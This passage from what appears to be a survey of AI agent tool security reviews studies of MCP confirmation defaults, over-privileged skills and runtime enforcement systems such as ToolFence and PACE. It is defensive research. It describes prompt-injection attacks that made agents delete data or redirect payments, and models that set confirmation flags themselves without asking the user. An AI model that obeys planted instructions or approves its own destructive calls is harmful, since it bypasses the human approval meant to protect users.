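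This 10% is much lower than the half of listings in which Pandey and colleagues found evidence of shell access, because a skill that needs a shell for the requested task isn't over-privileged. The figure is also based on actions the agent carried out in the sandbox, which avoids part of the problem of inferring behaviour from code. But Wu and colleagues wrote the requests to trigger the suspect actions, so the figure is the share of skills that exceed at least one plausible request. It doesn't measure how often skills exceed the requests people actually make.

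#### Checking SkillScope's count

SkillScope relies on a model's judgment at most stages, so it can misclassify skills. On 200 hand-labelled skills, it found 95 of the 100 over-privileged ones and wrongly flagged 6 of the 100 benign ones. Most skills in the large collection are probably benign, so a 6% false-positive rate could produce many false alarms. Applied to the roughly 61,700 skills that SkillScope didn't confirm as over-privileged, that rate would produce about 3,700 false alarms, more than half the number of skills it did confirm (6,590).

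A separate audit suggests that false alarms are much less common. Human reviewers checked 300 of the confirmed skills and agreed with 282, which after weighting implies that about 94% of the 6,590 are valid. The two results may be compatible. The researchers chose the 200 test skills to cover a range of sensitive operations, while most skills in the large collection contained no suspect action and so were unlikely to trigger a false alarm.

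The audit may somewhat overstate SkillScope's accuracy, though. The reviewers worked from evidence that SkillScope had assembled, including its explanation of each case, so they might have agreed with it more readily than if they had started from the skill alone. They also didn't review a sample of the skills that SkillScope had passed, so the audit doesn't show how many cases SkillScope missed.

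#### Repairing the skills

Wu and colleagues also used SkillScope to rewrite the 95 over-privileged skills it had found in the test set. SkillScope adds a condition that permits an over-privileged action only when the user's request calls for it. With these conditions, the agent completed all 249 legitimate tasks, and over-privileged actions ran in 54 cases, down from 472. If the actions were removed entirely, only 144 of the legitimate tasks could still be completed.

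The conditions are mostly sentences in the skill's instructions. SkillScope splits scripts into separate pieces and adds instructions on which one to run, leaving the choice to the model. The researchers attribute some of the remaining 54 cases to agents that missed the restriction in the surrounding text. They then tested the rewritten skills in four commercial coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Depending on the agent, 27 to 38 of the 279 over-privileged actions that had run before the rewrite still ran.

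## Whether a destructive call reaches a person under default settings

A manifest may be missing or wrong, so the shop might prefer a simpler safeguard: having a person approve each dangerous call before it runs. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the host can prompt that person before it forwards the call, which MCP recommends but doesn't require, or the server can send back a question after it receives the call. *When Neither Side Confirms* examines host and server source code to estimate how often a destructive call reaches a person under default settings.

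### How a server asks a question

MCP's name for a server's question to the user is elicitation. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) gives the sequence under the July 2026 revision:

1. With each request, the host declares whether it can relay questions to the user.
2. The host forwards a tool call, and the server replies with a question instead of running the tool.
3. The host shows the user the question and which server sent it. The user can accept, decline or dismiss it.
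4. The host sends the call again with the user's answer, and the server runs the tool or refuses.

The shop's refund server could use this to ask an employee, "Refund $80 for order 1042?" A server can also direct the user to a web page, for example to enter payment details that must not pass through the host. In that case "accept" means only that the user agreed to open the page, so a server that treated it as approval would pay the refund before the employee had approved it.

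If the host hasn't declared support for elicitation, the server must not send the question. Model Context Protocol requires servers to handle cases where the host fails to process a question, but doesn't specify whether the server should then run the tool or refuse. The server also can't detect whether the host has already prompted the user.

### One call that nobody approves

*When Neither Side Confirms* describes a database server from MCP's official registry with a tool that deletes a whole database. The tool asks the user to confirm through elicitation, but proceeds without asking if the host doesn't support elicitation. By default, 26 of the 41 hosts in the study neither relay such questions nor have any approval step for MCP calls. They include the coding agent Cline, the chat application LibreChat, and two kits for building agents, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Semantic Kernel.

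Suppose someone using one of these hosts asks the agent to delete an old test database, and the model picks the live one by mistake:

1. The model proposes the call with the live database's name.
2. The host forwards it without a prompt and without declaring support for elicitation.
3. The server finds that it can't ask, so it skips the question.
4. The server deletes the live database.

Anyone who had reviewed the server's code beforehand would have found a confirmation step, but on this host it never runs.

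Some server developers deliberately leave confirmation to the client. A server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", according to its documentation. A server for Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines, also proceeds by default when its rules require confirmation but elicitation is unavailable.

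### Five tiers of confirmation

The researchers call a tool destructive if some call to it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. The shop's refund, email and shell tools all qualify. They assign each destructive MCP tool to one of five tiers, according to what its server does by default. The table assumes a host that never prompts by itself:

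| Tier | What the server does | Host relays questions | Host doesn't relay them |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | nothing | tool runs | tool runs |
| T1 | labels the tool destructive | tool runs | tool runs |
| T2 | requires a confirmation the model can supply | tool can run without a person's answer, or server asks first | tool runs once the model confirms |
| T3 | asks if it can, otherwise proceeds | server asks the user | tool runs |
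| T4 | refuses without a person's answer | server asks the user | server refuses |

Some T4 tools have their own approval channel, such as a web page, so they can reach a person regardless of what the host supports. The database tool is in T3.

#### How the researchers sampled and labelled tools

The official registry linked to 17,554 eligible GitHub repositories in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. The researchers took the 200 with the most stars and 800 at random from the rest. A rule-based program, the extractor, searched the code for tools and flagged those that might be destructive, for instance because their names contained "delete". After setting aside 100 tools used to develop the extractor, the researchers sampled 366 of the remaining 1,895 flagged tools.

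Two language models from different developers labelled each sampled tool independently, and a third settled their disagreements. They classed 269 of the tools as destructive.

Two people then labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers. They assigned the same tier as the models to 58. They also agreed with the models about whether a tool was destructive for 51 of the 56 tools they were sure about. In the other five cases, the models had labelled a tool destructive when the people considered its action reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. The models therefore probably overcount destructive tools somewhat, but they seem to classify how a tool confirms accurately. The models also assigned the correct tier to all 20 tools that the researchers had edited to a known tier, and to 30 small servers written as tests.

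The extractor is a bigger source of uncertainty, because it missed most of the destructive tools in the 40 repositories that the researchers checked in full. They added the missed tools to the sample, with weights, before calculating the shares.

#### What servers do

An estimated 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation (95% interval: 82% to 95%). Of all destructive tools, about 70% are in T0, about 20% in T1, and 8.9% in T2. T3 and T4 together make up less than 1%, and the researchers give no intervals for them because so few repositories contain such tools.

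The 90% figure depends heavily on the 40 repositories. Among the destructive tools the extractor flagged, 28% were in T2, compared with 8.9% after the correction, partly because the extractor looks for confirmation code and so finds tools that have it. Still, leaving out any one of the repositories that contributed missed tools keeps the figure between 87% and 91%. The split between T0 and T1 is much less certain, with an interval for T0 of 43% to 88%.

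Only 36 of the 1,000 repositories mention elicitation, and 19 use it by default to ask a person before a destructive action, for 168 tools in total. If the host can't relay the question, 100 of these tools accept a confirmation from the model instead, 30 proceed without confirmation, and 38 refuse. More than three quarters of these tools can therefore run without a person's answer.

### When the model confirms its own call

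A T2 tool might have an argument called `confirm` and run only if it is true. A blocked call may lead a careful model to check with the user. But the model fills in the arguments, as it does with the confidence score in Agentao's example, so it can also set `confirm` to true without asking.

The test used a small server that could delete notes held in memory. Agents were asked to delete one note under the hosts' default approval settings. When the tool had only a destructive label, the coding agent opencode and four kits deleted the note without an approval prompt. When the tool required a flag, the model supplied it. Two other hosts, Crush and Codex CLI, showed an approval dialog when run interactively, and cancelling it prevented the call. Codex CLI blocked the call when no user was present to approve it.

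In a second set of runs, the list of notes contained a planted instruction to delete an additional note. The researchers ran five low-cost models 240 times each across the four kits. One model never deleted the extra note. The other four deleted it in 479 of their 960 runs, with totals ranging from 10 to 215 per model. The kit mattered much less, with between 105 and 126 of these deletions in each.

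| Protection on the tool | Attempted deletions of the extra note | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| destructive label only | 180 | 180 |
| flag, not mentioned in the planted text | 169 | 127 |
| flag, mentioned in the planted text | 175 | 172 |

The flag stopped about a quarter of attempts when the planted text didn't mention it, and almost none when it did. Models also set the flag during ordinary work. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was the only model that never followed the planted instruction. But for the deletion the user had requested, it set the flag on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had requested it and without asking the user.

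Stronger models might follow planted instructions less often, so the 479 deletions are weak evidence of how often such attacks would succeed elsewhere. The result for the destructive label is more general, because nothing stops a call the model issues when the host has no approval step and the server has no check.

### What hosts do by default

The researchers also selected 41 open-source hosts, favouring popular projects. An AI coding agent traced the code that each host runs for an ordinary MCP call in a fresh installation. A second agent, from another vendor, independently traced 20 of the hosts and reached the same result for each.

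| Default for an ordinary MCP call | Applications | Kits for building agents |
|---|---|---|
| prompts the user | 7 | 0 |
| decides from the tool's labels | 1 | 0 |
| lets a language model decide | 1 | 0 |
| no approval step | 16 | 16 |

The seven applications that ask the user for approval include VS Code, Gemini CLI and Zed. Cline, Goose, LibreChat, n8n and OpenHands are among the 16 applications with no approval step. Qwen Code, which began as a copy of Gemini CLI, has replaced the approval prompt with a classifier.

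Marking a tool as destructive changed nothing on 39 of the 41 hosts. Some of these hosts prompt the user even without the label, and the rest don't prompt even with it. The exceptions are Codex CLI, which uses labels to decide when to prompt, and Qwen Code.

Kits are unfinished products, and their makers may expect developers to add an approval step. Seven of the 16 kits have an approval option that is off by default, five have only a general hook where a developer can insert a check, and four have neither. If the shop built its host from one of these kits and followed the documentation's minimal example, the agent would issue refunds without anyone's approval.

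#### A larger count of applications

*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined far more hosts in less detail. It used a language model to look for three kinds of control in selected files from each of 1,723 applications on GitHub. Of the 1,714 with a clear answer, 638 (37.2%) had a step that blocks a tool call until the user approves it.

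This figure is close to the 8 of 25 applications (32%) in the smaller study that prompt under fixed rules, but Majeed and colleagues recorded whether an approval step exists in the code, while *When Neither Side Confirms* traced whether it runs by default. For example, Majeed and colleagues cite 5ire as an application that asks before each call, but *When Neither Side Confirms* found no approval step on its default path. The prompt might be off in a new installation, or the code might have changed between the versions the two teams read.

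Allowed lists are more common. In 77.2% of the applications, the software checks at run time whether the user has enabled a server or tool and can reject the call if not, so the list limits which tools the model can use. A fifth of the applications have neither an allowed list nor an approval step, so the model can call any connected tool. Most of these keep logs, which might help the shop find a bad refund afterwards.

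The language model's labels seem fairly reliable. They matched human labels in 96.5% of the cases checked in a random sample of 30 applications, excluding those where the model was unsure. However, the model read only selected files from each project and could count an approval step only if those files clearly showed one, so it may have missed some.

Coding agents have a similar mix of settings. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, looked for ten security-related mechanisms in 40 coding agents and found that about half of those they could confirm are off by default. One of the ten, automatic approval, is safer off. In their trials on six coding agents, switching it on raised the success rate of attacks from 29.2% to 95.6%, although the agents also completed more legitimate tasks.

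### Pairing tools with hosts

A tool with no confirmation is safe enough on a host that prompts, and a host with no prompt may be safe with a server that asks. The researchers therefore paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host and worked out what happens to a call by default:

| Outcome | Share of pairs, 25 applications | Share of pairs, all 41 hosts |
|---|---|---|
| host prompts | 31.9% | 19.5% |
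| server asks through elicitation | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| server asks through its own channel | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| server refuses | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| host's classifier decides | 3.9% | 2.4% |
| no enforced approval | 60.7% | 74.9% |

Sixteen of the 25 host applications (64%) have no approval step, and 60.7% of pairs run without approval, so servers catch only a few of the calls that these hosts let through. Adding the destructive tools that the extractor missed raises the share for all hosts from 74.9% to 77.3%.

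The applications' figure is more useful than the one for all hosts, because the kits are unfinished by design. It still depends on which applications the researchers chose. When they added seven closed-source products, including Claude Code and Cursor, the unapproved share fell from 60.7% to 47.5%, though they had to rely on documentation for these. The figure also counts each application equally, however many people use it, and doesn't account for how often people use each tool or whether they have changed the settings. It therefore doesn't measure the share of real destructive calls that go unapproved.

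### What it would cost to ask more often

The table gives the study's calculations of what would happen in the 25 applications if every host or every server adopted a different default. For tools that the extractor flagged but the models judged harmless, the last column gives the share of pairs in which the user still gets a question.

| Default | Destructive, unapproved | Destructive, refused by server | Harmless, user asked |
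|---|---|---|---|
| current | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| every host relays elicitation | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| every host prompts unless a label marks the tool safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| every destructive tool refuses without a person's answer | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Changing the hosts' prompts achieves much more than relaying servers' questions, which achieves little because so few servers send any. In the third row, hosts prompt for every tool whose author hasn't marked it read-only or non-destructive, which follows MCP's own defaults for missing labels. The remaining 5.4% consists of destructive tools that are labeled safe and have no effective confirmation in the server.

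That figure is too optimistic because it covers only tools the extractor flagged. With the missed tools included, at least 10.6% of pairs across all 41 hosts would still run without approval. The true share may be higher, since the researchers had to assume that tools the extractor never found had no labels and would therefore trigger a prompt.

Most hosts currently ignore safety labels, so a tool author gains little by marking a tool safe. If hosts prompted the user on every call to an unlabeled tool, authors would have a reason to add a label, and some would probably mark a tool safe even though it can do damage. A host could limit this by skipping the prompt only for tools marked read-only, but users would then see more prompts.

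Users would also face many more prompts for harmless tools. Among the harmless tools that the extractor flagged, the share of pairs in which the user is asked would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. That increase can't be generalised to all harmless calls, because the extractor picked out tools that looked dangerous, but an unlabelled look-up would trigger a prompt too. If none of the shop's tools had labels, a refund that needed an order look-up, a payment and an email would require three approvals. An accurate read-only label on the look-up would remove one of them. Extra prompts also protect the shop less if employees stop reading them, and the study measures only whether the host asks.

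Making the servers stricter would eliminate unapproved calls, but 71.0% of the applications' pairs would end in refusal because most applications can't relay the server's question to the user. In 14.4% of pairs across all 41 hosts, the server would needlessly refuse a call that the user had already approved at the host's prompt, because the server can't detect that approval.

The researchers suggest letting a host declare that it obtains human approval. A server could then accept a destructive call from such a host and refuse it from one that neither prompts the user nor relays questions to them. The server would have to trust this declaration, though, much as hosts now have to decide whether to trust a server's labels.

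### Calls that come from somewhere else

An approval prompt in the host covers only calls that pass through that host. Suppose the shop's refund server logs in to the payment provider when it starts, then accepts any call that reaches it. An employee approves each refund the support agent proposes. But another program that can reach the server over the network can request a refund directly, without triggering the prompt. The server will pay that refund with the same login, so the payment provider can't distinguish it from an approved one.

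Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, looked for this weakness in 6,137 MCP servers. Their program traces the code from each tool call to any sensitive operation and looks for a check on the caller along the way. Where the code alone doesn't settle the matter, it runs the tool to see whether the call succeeds. It found 2,846 servers (46.4%) that don't tie authorization to the caller. These have one or more of three faults:

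- 1,279 include tools that make no authorization check.
- 242 include tools that check once, store the result and reuse it for later calls.
- 1,639 include tools that check during use, but incompletely or by relying on stored state that may belong to another caller.

The 46.4% may be too low. The paper lists only 2,554 servers as secure, which leaves 737 in neither group. If the program couldn't assess those 737, the share among the rest would be about 53%. In a test on 100 projects, the authorization check had a false-positive rate below 5% and missed 8% to 10% of cases, so errors of that size wouldn't change the estimate much.

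It is less clear how many of these servers an outsider could exploit. Huang and colleagues assume that an attacker can send calls to the server after a legitimate user has authorized it. But many MCP servers run as local processes that communicate with a single host, and the team placed these behind a proxy to test them. Their count may therefore include servers that no other caller could normally reach.

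Only 35% of the servers with more than 1,000 GitHub stars were secure, compared with 48% of those with 50 or fewer, although the popular group was small. Huang and colleagues blame the servers' code rather than the protocol, which requires servers to control access but leaves the method to their developers. The shop's fix therefore belongs in the refund server, which should check that every call comes from the support host.

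## Controlled tests of enforcement outside the model

Checking who sent a call doesn't help when an attacker has manipulated the model, because the call still comes from the right host. The shop then needs software that can block the call regardless of the model's output. Several research teams have built such software and tested it on simulated attacks. AgentBound limits what each MCP server can reach. ToolFence, PACE and ToolGuardian allow or block each call, and ToolGuardian also vets tools before anyone uses them.

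### AgentBound: a container around each server

In AgentBound, a server declares its powers in a file called an AgentManifest, and a program called AgentBox enforces them. To choose the vocabulary, Bühler and colleagues collected 16 uses of AI agents from 11 papers, matched each to Android permissions, and compared the result with the permission system on Macs. They dropped phone-only powers such as body sensors, merged precise and approximate location, and added powers that desktop programs need. The final list has 18 capabilities:

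| Group | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Files | read, write, delete |
| System | read settings, change settings, run commands, manage other processes |
| Network | outgoing connections, incoming connections, Bluetooth |
| Devices | camera, microphone, speaker, screen capture |
| Other | location, notifications, read clipboard, write clipboard |

"Settings" here means environment variables, which often hold passwords and keys.

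A capability doesn't name a particular file or address. `mcp.ac.network.client`, for example, covers outgoing connections in general, so AgentBound narrows it when the server starts. For the shop's email server, the steps would be:

1. The developer's manifest lists outgoing connections and reading settings.
2. The host asks the shop which address and which setting. The shop approves the mail provider's address and the setting that holds the mail password.
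3. AgentBox creates a container, an isolated environment with its own view of files and network, and puts only that setting in it.
4. Inside the container, AgentBox installs the server's package, looks up the mail provider's numerical address, adds it to a firewall and blocks all other traffic.

If the host requests something outside the manifest, such as access to a folder, AgentBox aborts the run. The server therefore gets only what both the manifest and the shop allow. When a server needs files, AgentBox makes the approved folder visible inside the container, read-only if the user chose that.

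The fourth step may leave two gaps. The firewall starts restricting traffic only after installation, so a malicious installation script could first send out any data in the container. Unrelated websites can also share an IP address, so approving one may admit others. AgentBox currently offers precise control over files, settings and the network. It could only allow or block a camera or microphone as a whole, and even that would need further work on Windows.

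#### Which attacks it blocked

Bühler and colleagues first wrote a server that steals SSH keys, which are files used to log in to other computers. Without AgentBox, the server read a key and sent it out. With network access blocked, it could read the key but not send it. With file access restricted as well, it couldn't read the key.

The next test used 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBox stopped eight, let five through, and stopped only some of the attacks in the last, which combined several. One of the eight was the maps server that secretly contacts an unrelated address. Another changed its tool description after a few uses to make the agent read a configuration file and collect the keys in it.

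The attacks that got through used only permitted powers or didn't involve system resources at all. In one, the description of a server for telling the time contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers, made with a different server, to an address the attacker chose. The transfer tool and its network connection were both allowed, and only the recipient was wrong. In another, the attacker could insert commands into the database queries of a server that needed the database for its ordinary work.

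The researchers report that AgentBox blocked all nine attacks that needed undeclared system resources, which confirms that the container does what it was designed to do. The attacks it failed to block better show the risks the shop would still face. If the email developer changed his server to blind-copy himself on every message, AgentBox would allow it because the messages would still go out through the approved mail provider.

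The test conditions also favoured AgentBox. The researchers wrote the manifests for ten of the servers by hand during testing, and one tester approved the permissions. A shop employee who approves access to a whole home folder to get a server working would have much less protection.

AgentBox added an average of only 0.6 ms to each basic operation on a Mac and 0.29 ms on Linux. Starting a server took about 90 to 320 ms longer on the Mac and 180 to 430 ms longer on Linux, not counting the time to download and install the package. A server usually starts once per session, so few users would notice the delay.

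#### Manifests that a model writes

Few MCP servers come with such a manifest, so Bühler and colleagues had language models write them from each server's code and documentation. A small model wrote five drafts of each manifest, and a larger one merged them. They ran this process on 296 popular servers.

The paper reports that 80.9% of the generated manifests are accurate, but this figure is based on few replies. The developers of 96 servers received manifests, and 74% didn't respond. The paper's percentages imply 17 acceptances, 4 rejections and 4 discussions still open. The 80.9% is 17 out of 21, which leaves out the open discussions. Developers who replied may not be typical, and some acceptances were as brief as "All seems correct!"

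Two of the authors also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, 24 each. The generated manifests agreed with theirs on 787 of 816 yes-or-no entries, or 96.4%. This measure is generous because most servers need only a few capabilities, so even a blank manifest would score roughly 80%, judging by how often each capability appears across the 296 servers. By a stricter measure, 28 of the 48 generated manifests matched the handwritten ones on every entry.

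Of the 29 mismatches, 23 were powers the models left out and 6 were powers they added. As with Android apps, enforcement would tend to expose the omissions but not the additions.

According to the generated manifests, 83% of the servers need outgoing connections and 74% need to read files, the two permissions an attacker needs to steal data. For most servers, then, much of the protection has to come from which folder and address the user approves.

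### ToolFence: where each argument came from

AgentBox allowed the redirected cryptocurrency transfer because it doesn't check the recipient. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) focuses on attacks of this kind, in which the agent uses the right tool with an argument the attacker chose.

Before the agent starts, a separate model reads the user's request and a reviewed list of tools, but no outside content. It writes down the calls the task needs, how often the agent may make each one, and a rule for each argument. Suppose a shop employee types, "Refund $80 on order 1042 and email the customer." The rules could be:

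| Argument | Rule |
|---|---|
| order number | exactly 1042, from the request |
| refund amount | exactly $80, from the request |
| email address | must come from the email field of the order look-up |
| text of the email | the agent may choose |

Ordinary code then checks every proposed call:

allowed = right stage of the task ∧ tool and effect match ∧ arguments obey their rules ∧ uses left > 0

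If a note on the order contains an instruction to email a stranger, ToolFence blocks the call because the address doesn't match the order's email field. ToolFence also reserves one of the agent's permitted uses before each call runs, so an agent allowed one refund can't get three by proposing them together.

If the first model omits the capability for a call the task needs, a second model reviews that capability against the user's request. If the second model approves, ToolFence adds the capability and the agent has to propose the call again.

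ToolFence treats the user's request as the source of authority, so it suits an employee's assistant better than the shop's support agent, whose user is a customer. If the customer asks for $500, the rule for the amount could become "exactly $500" unless the shop's own rules or records determine the amount.

#### Attack success and task completion

The researchers tested ToolFence with four models on four published test sets. In AgentDojo, the attacker's instructions are in material such as emails, files and web pages. MCPTox puts them in tool descriptions. The ASB tests combine planted instructions in tool results with false entries in the agent's memory. AgentLAB spreads each attack over many records, so that the harmful step comes only after several legitimate ones.

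The table shows results for the model Qwen3-max with and without ToolFence. Attack success is the share of attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

| Test set | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% | 55.2% → 62.1% |
| ASB | 40.2% → 4.2% | 71.5% → 67.2% | 46.3% → 48.4% |
| MCPTox | 38.1% → 6.1% | 67.2% → 65.4% | 43.4% → 56.2% |
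| AgentLAB | 76.3% → 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% | 35.1% → 50.3% |

ToolFence reduced ordinary task completion only slightly and helped the agent finish more tasks under attack. In a timed sample of 200 AgentDojo cases, the average run took 10.3 seconds with ToolFence and 6.3 seconds without a defence.

For comparison, Li and colleagues tested a filter that has the model pick the tools relevant to a task and hides the rest. On AgentDojo, the filter cut attack success to 1.5%, but ordinary task completion fell from 66.3% to 48.3%. It worked less well when the attacker reused a tool the task already needed, because the filter doesn't check the tool's arguments.

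Excluding AgentDojo, the main ToolFence results for Qwen3-max contain 108 percentages, all with a first decimal digit between 1 and 5. In measured rates, 0 and 6 through 9 would normally appear about as often. The cause isn't clear, but these results need independent replication before anyone relies on them.

#### Which parts did the work

The researchers also tested ToolFence with parts switched off, using Llama 3.3 on ASB. Without the rules on arguments, attack success rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. Without the second model's reviews, attack success stayed at about 5%, but task completion under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% with no defence. The first model's policies apparently left out many calls that the tasks needed.

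In another experiment, the researchers collected 285 unauthorised calls and added one check at a time:

| Checks in use | Unauthorised calls admitted |
|---|---|
| tool only | 254 |
| + source of the arguments | 231 |
| + stage of the task | 118 |
| + number of uses | 5 |

None of these checks rejected any of the 227 legitimate calls. Checking only the tool let through 89% of the unauthorised calls, which supports the earlier point that a list of tool names is a weak limit. The size of each later drop in that share is less informative, because the researchers deliberately added calls made at the wrong stage and calls that repeated used-up permissions.

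The last five admissions came from a single task in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. ToolFence allowed the number because it came from the user.

### PACE: which data can influence a call

PACE, by Li and colleagues (a different team from the one behind ToolFence), starts from a limit on reviewing tools before use. Two skills might share the same code for sending an email, while one skill's instructions tell the model to use a fixed template and the other's tell it to copy in a password. A reviewer who examines only the code can't tell them apart. Li and colleagues prove more generally that if the evidence at review is the same for a safe skill and a leaking one, no sound review can exempt either from checks at run time.

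PACE decides on each call just before the call runs, using two checks. The path check keeps a graph of which data fed into which calls and searches it for a route from private or untrusted data to a harmful effect. The authority check works out what the call would do and compares that with powers derived from the user's request. Fixed code derives these powers, so the agent's model can't grant itself more.

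#### The proofs and the tests concern different versions

Li and colleagues describe two versions of PACE. In the certified version, a call must pass both the path check and the authority check. They prove that this version cuts every recorded route to a harmful effect, given several assumptions, such as complete records of how data moved. All their experiments used the other version, which can restore a call the path check blocked if the authority check accepts it. A restored call may still have a route from private data to the outside, so the proof doesn't cover it.

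Across eight benchmarks and three models, the tested version of PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. On AgentDojo's most successful group of attacks, it cut the rate from 48% to 0% with Qwen, from nearly 100% to 5% with DeepSeek, and from 100% to 8% with an OpenAI model. Task completion on the full benchmarks fell by at most three percentage points. The weakest result was on InjecAgent-Enhanced, a strengthened set of attacks, where 31% succeeded against the OpenAI model, compared with 51% without PACE.

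#### What the path check added

The researchers also ran 1,167 cases with different parts of PACE switched on. The table shows two of the benchmarks. The complete system includes a third part, which mainly reduces needless refusals.

| Parts in use | AgentDojo: attacks succeeding | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks succeeding | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
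| path check | 0% | 13.6% | 0% | 0% |
| authority check | 0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| complete system | 0% | 67.2% | 0% | 33.3% |

Used alone, the path check stopped attacks because it blocked nearly all calls. On AgentDyn, whose tasks require the agent to change its plan as it goes, it proposed to intervene in 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls, or 88%. Successful tasks succeeded because the authority check restored blocked calls. Cautious information-flow tracking tends to cause this kind of overblocking.

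The complete system also halved task completion on AgentDyn in this experiment, but reduced it by less than three points on the full benchmark. Li and colleagues point out that the smaller set has a different mix of tasks. An operator therefore can't assume that the drop will be under three points on its own tasks.

### ToolGuardian: rules over observed behaviour

ToolFence and PACE need a trustworthy account of what each tool does. Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, gather that account themselves, from four sources:

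1. the tool's description;
2. its requests to the operating system while it runs;
3. its effects in a test environment with simulated outside services;
4. its source code, if available.

ToolGuardian converts the evidence into short facts and applies rules in a logic-programming language. One of the paper's examples rejects any tool that can both run shell commands and use the network:

```
deny(Tool) :-
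    capability(Tool, shell_exec),
    network_access(Tool).
```

ToolGuardian uses the same facts to vet a tool before installation and to decide later whether to allow its calls. At run time, it also checks what the task permits and what the agent has already done. It can allow network access for a weather query but refuse it after the agent has read private files.

#### Vetting 16 tools

The vetting test used eight benign tools and eight malicious variants of real ones. The variants kept the original descriptions and visible functions but had harmful code added. The table shows the decisions of the logic rules as evidence accumulated:

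| Evidence | Malicious tools rejected | Benign tools rejected |
|---|---|---|
| description | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| + operating-system requests | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| + observed effects | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| + source code | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

Given only the tools' descriptions, the rules did no better than chance, which is unsurprising because the malicious tools kept the descriptions of the originals. When given source code as well, the rules caught one more malicious tool but also rejected two legitimate ones with powerful functions, including an administrative tool that can run programs and capture the screen.

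The results in the middle rows would be less useful to an operator than they look. ToolGuardian admitted all eight benign tools in those rows, but always with restrictions. When observed effects were included, it also gave restricted admission to the two malicious tools it didn't reject, so restricted admission didn't distinguish them from the benign tools.

Ravindran and Deochake compared the logic rules with ordinary code that adds up risk scores and with a language model applying the same policy. With observed effects included, all three reached 88% accuracy. The case for logic rules is that they give the same answer every time and a person can trace the reason for it, but this test didn't show that they catch more malicious tools.

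#### Deciding on calls

The run-time test had 20 scenarios, 12 with a single call and 8 with several. All three methods classified every scenario correctly. Ravindran and Deochake acknowledge that they designed the scenarios together with the rules, so a perfect score shows that the software implements the rules as intended, but gives little indication of how the rules would handle an attack they hadn't considered. The model also used about 2,700 input tokens per decision, which the logic rules don't need.

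### How the four systems compare

| System | What it declares | Who writes the policy | Where it blocks | What the tests left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBound | resources a server may use | developer or model; user adds details | container around the server | ordinary users giving approval |
| ToolFence | permitted calls, sources of arguments, number of uses | model, from the user's request | before each call | attacks adapted to ToolFence |
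| PACE | authorised effects and unsafe routes for data | fixed code, using schemas and rules the researchers prepared | before each call | the certified version |
| ToolGuardian | forbidden powers, effects and combinations | the researchers | at installation and before each call | scenarios written independently of the rules |

AgentBound could complement any of the others, because it limits what a server's own code does, which checks on the model's calls don't cover.

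#### Results for earlier defences

In all four cases, the researchers tested a system they had developed themselves. ToolFence and PACE were tested on published benchmarks, which is better than using only the researchers' own scenarios, but the researchers still chose the settings and ran the competing defences themselves.

Progent is an earlier system that checks tool calls against declared privileges. In the PACE experiments on MCPTox, Progent reduced attack success with the DeepSeek model from 57% to 20%, but refusals rose from under 1% to 67%. A simple allowlist did better on both measures, with 15% attack success and 8% refusals. On another benchmark, PASB, Progent let through 78% of attacks, while PACE let through 5%. A privilege system's performance depends on the privileges it is given, so these figures reflect Li and colleagues' set-up as well as Progent itself.

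The two studies' results for CaMeL show how much the set-up can matter. CaMeL has one model turn the user's request into a program and runs it in a restricted environment that tracks where each value came from. In the ToolFence experiments, no AgentDojo attack succeeded against CaMeL with any of four models. In the PACE experiments, the most successful group of AgentDojo attacks succeeded 0.3%, 28% and 36% of the time, depending on the model. The studies used different models, and the ToolFence figure is an average across six kinds of attack, so both results could be correct for their own conditions.

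ToolFence's 0% on AgentDojo and PACE's 0% to 8% don't show which system is better. For a fair comparison, an independent tester would have to run both with the same models against the same attacks.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack is one the tester chooses in advance. In an adaptive test, the attacker observes what the defence blocks and tries again. Real attackers can often do this, so a low success rate for fixed attacks may overstate the protection.

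The ToolFence tests used only fixed attacks. AgentLAB had refined its attacks over many rounds against a different model, then frozen them. ToolFence still let 20% to 38% of these through, depending on the model. An attacker who could refine them against ToolFence itself might get more through.

Coded rules are harder for such an attacker to exploit, since no wording can open a firewall or make one account number equal another. ToolFence's reviewing model is a more promising target. Li and colleagues warn that instructions spread over several records can make a harmful action look like a necessary step, so that the reviewer grants too much. The reviewer doesn't see the argument values when it decides on a new kind of capability. But ToolFence can also have a model judge an individual call, and that model can be shown up to 400 characters of source material for each argument, some of which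 an attacker might be able to write.

PACE is the only one of the four with a reported adaptive test. Li and colleagues took 30 AgentDojo cases in which the attacker wanted something the user's request didn't authorise. A program searched for successful wording, with up to 50 attempts per case. It succeeded in 21 cases when there was no defence, nine of them only after it had generated new wording, and in none against PACE. Zero successes in 30 cases is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 11%, and the test used only one model.

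The test also left out attackers' goals that the user's request authorises. The obvious way for an attacker to adapt to a declared limit is to stay inside it, as the time server did with AgentBox and the false landlord did with ToolFence. If an employee authorises the shop's agent to refund up to $100 on any order with a damage report, an attacker can file false damage reports and collect $100 each time without having to defeat the monitor.

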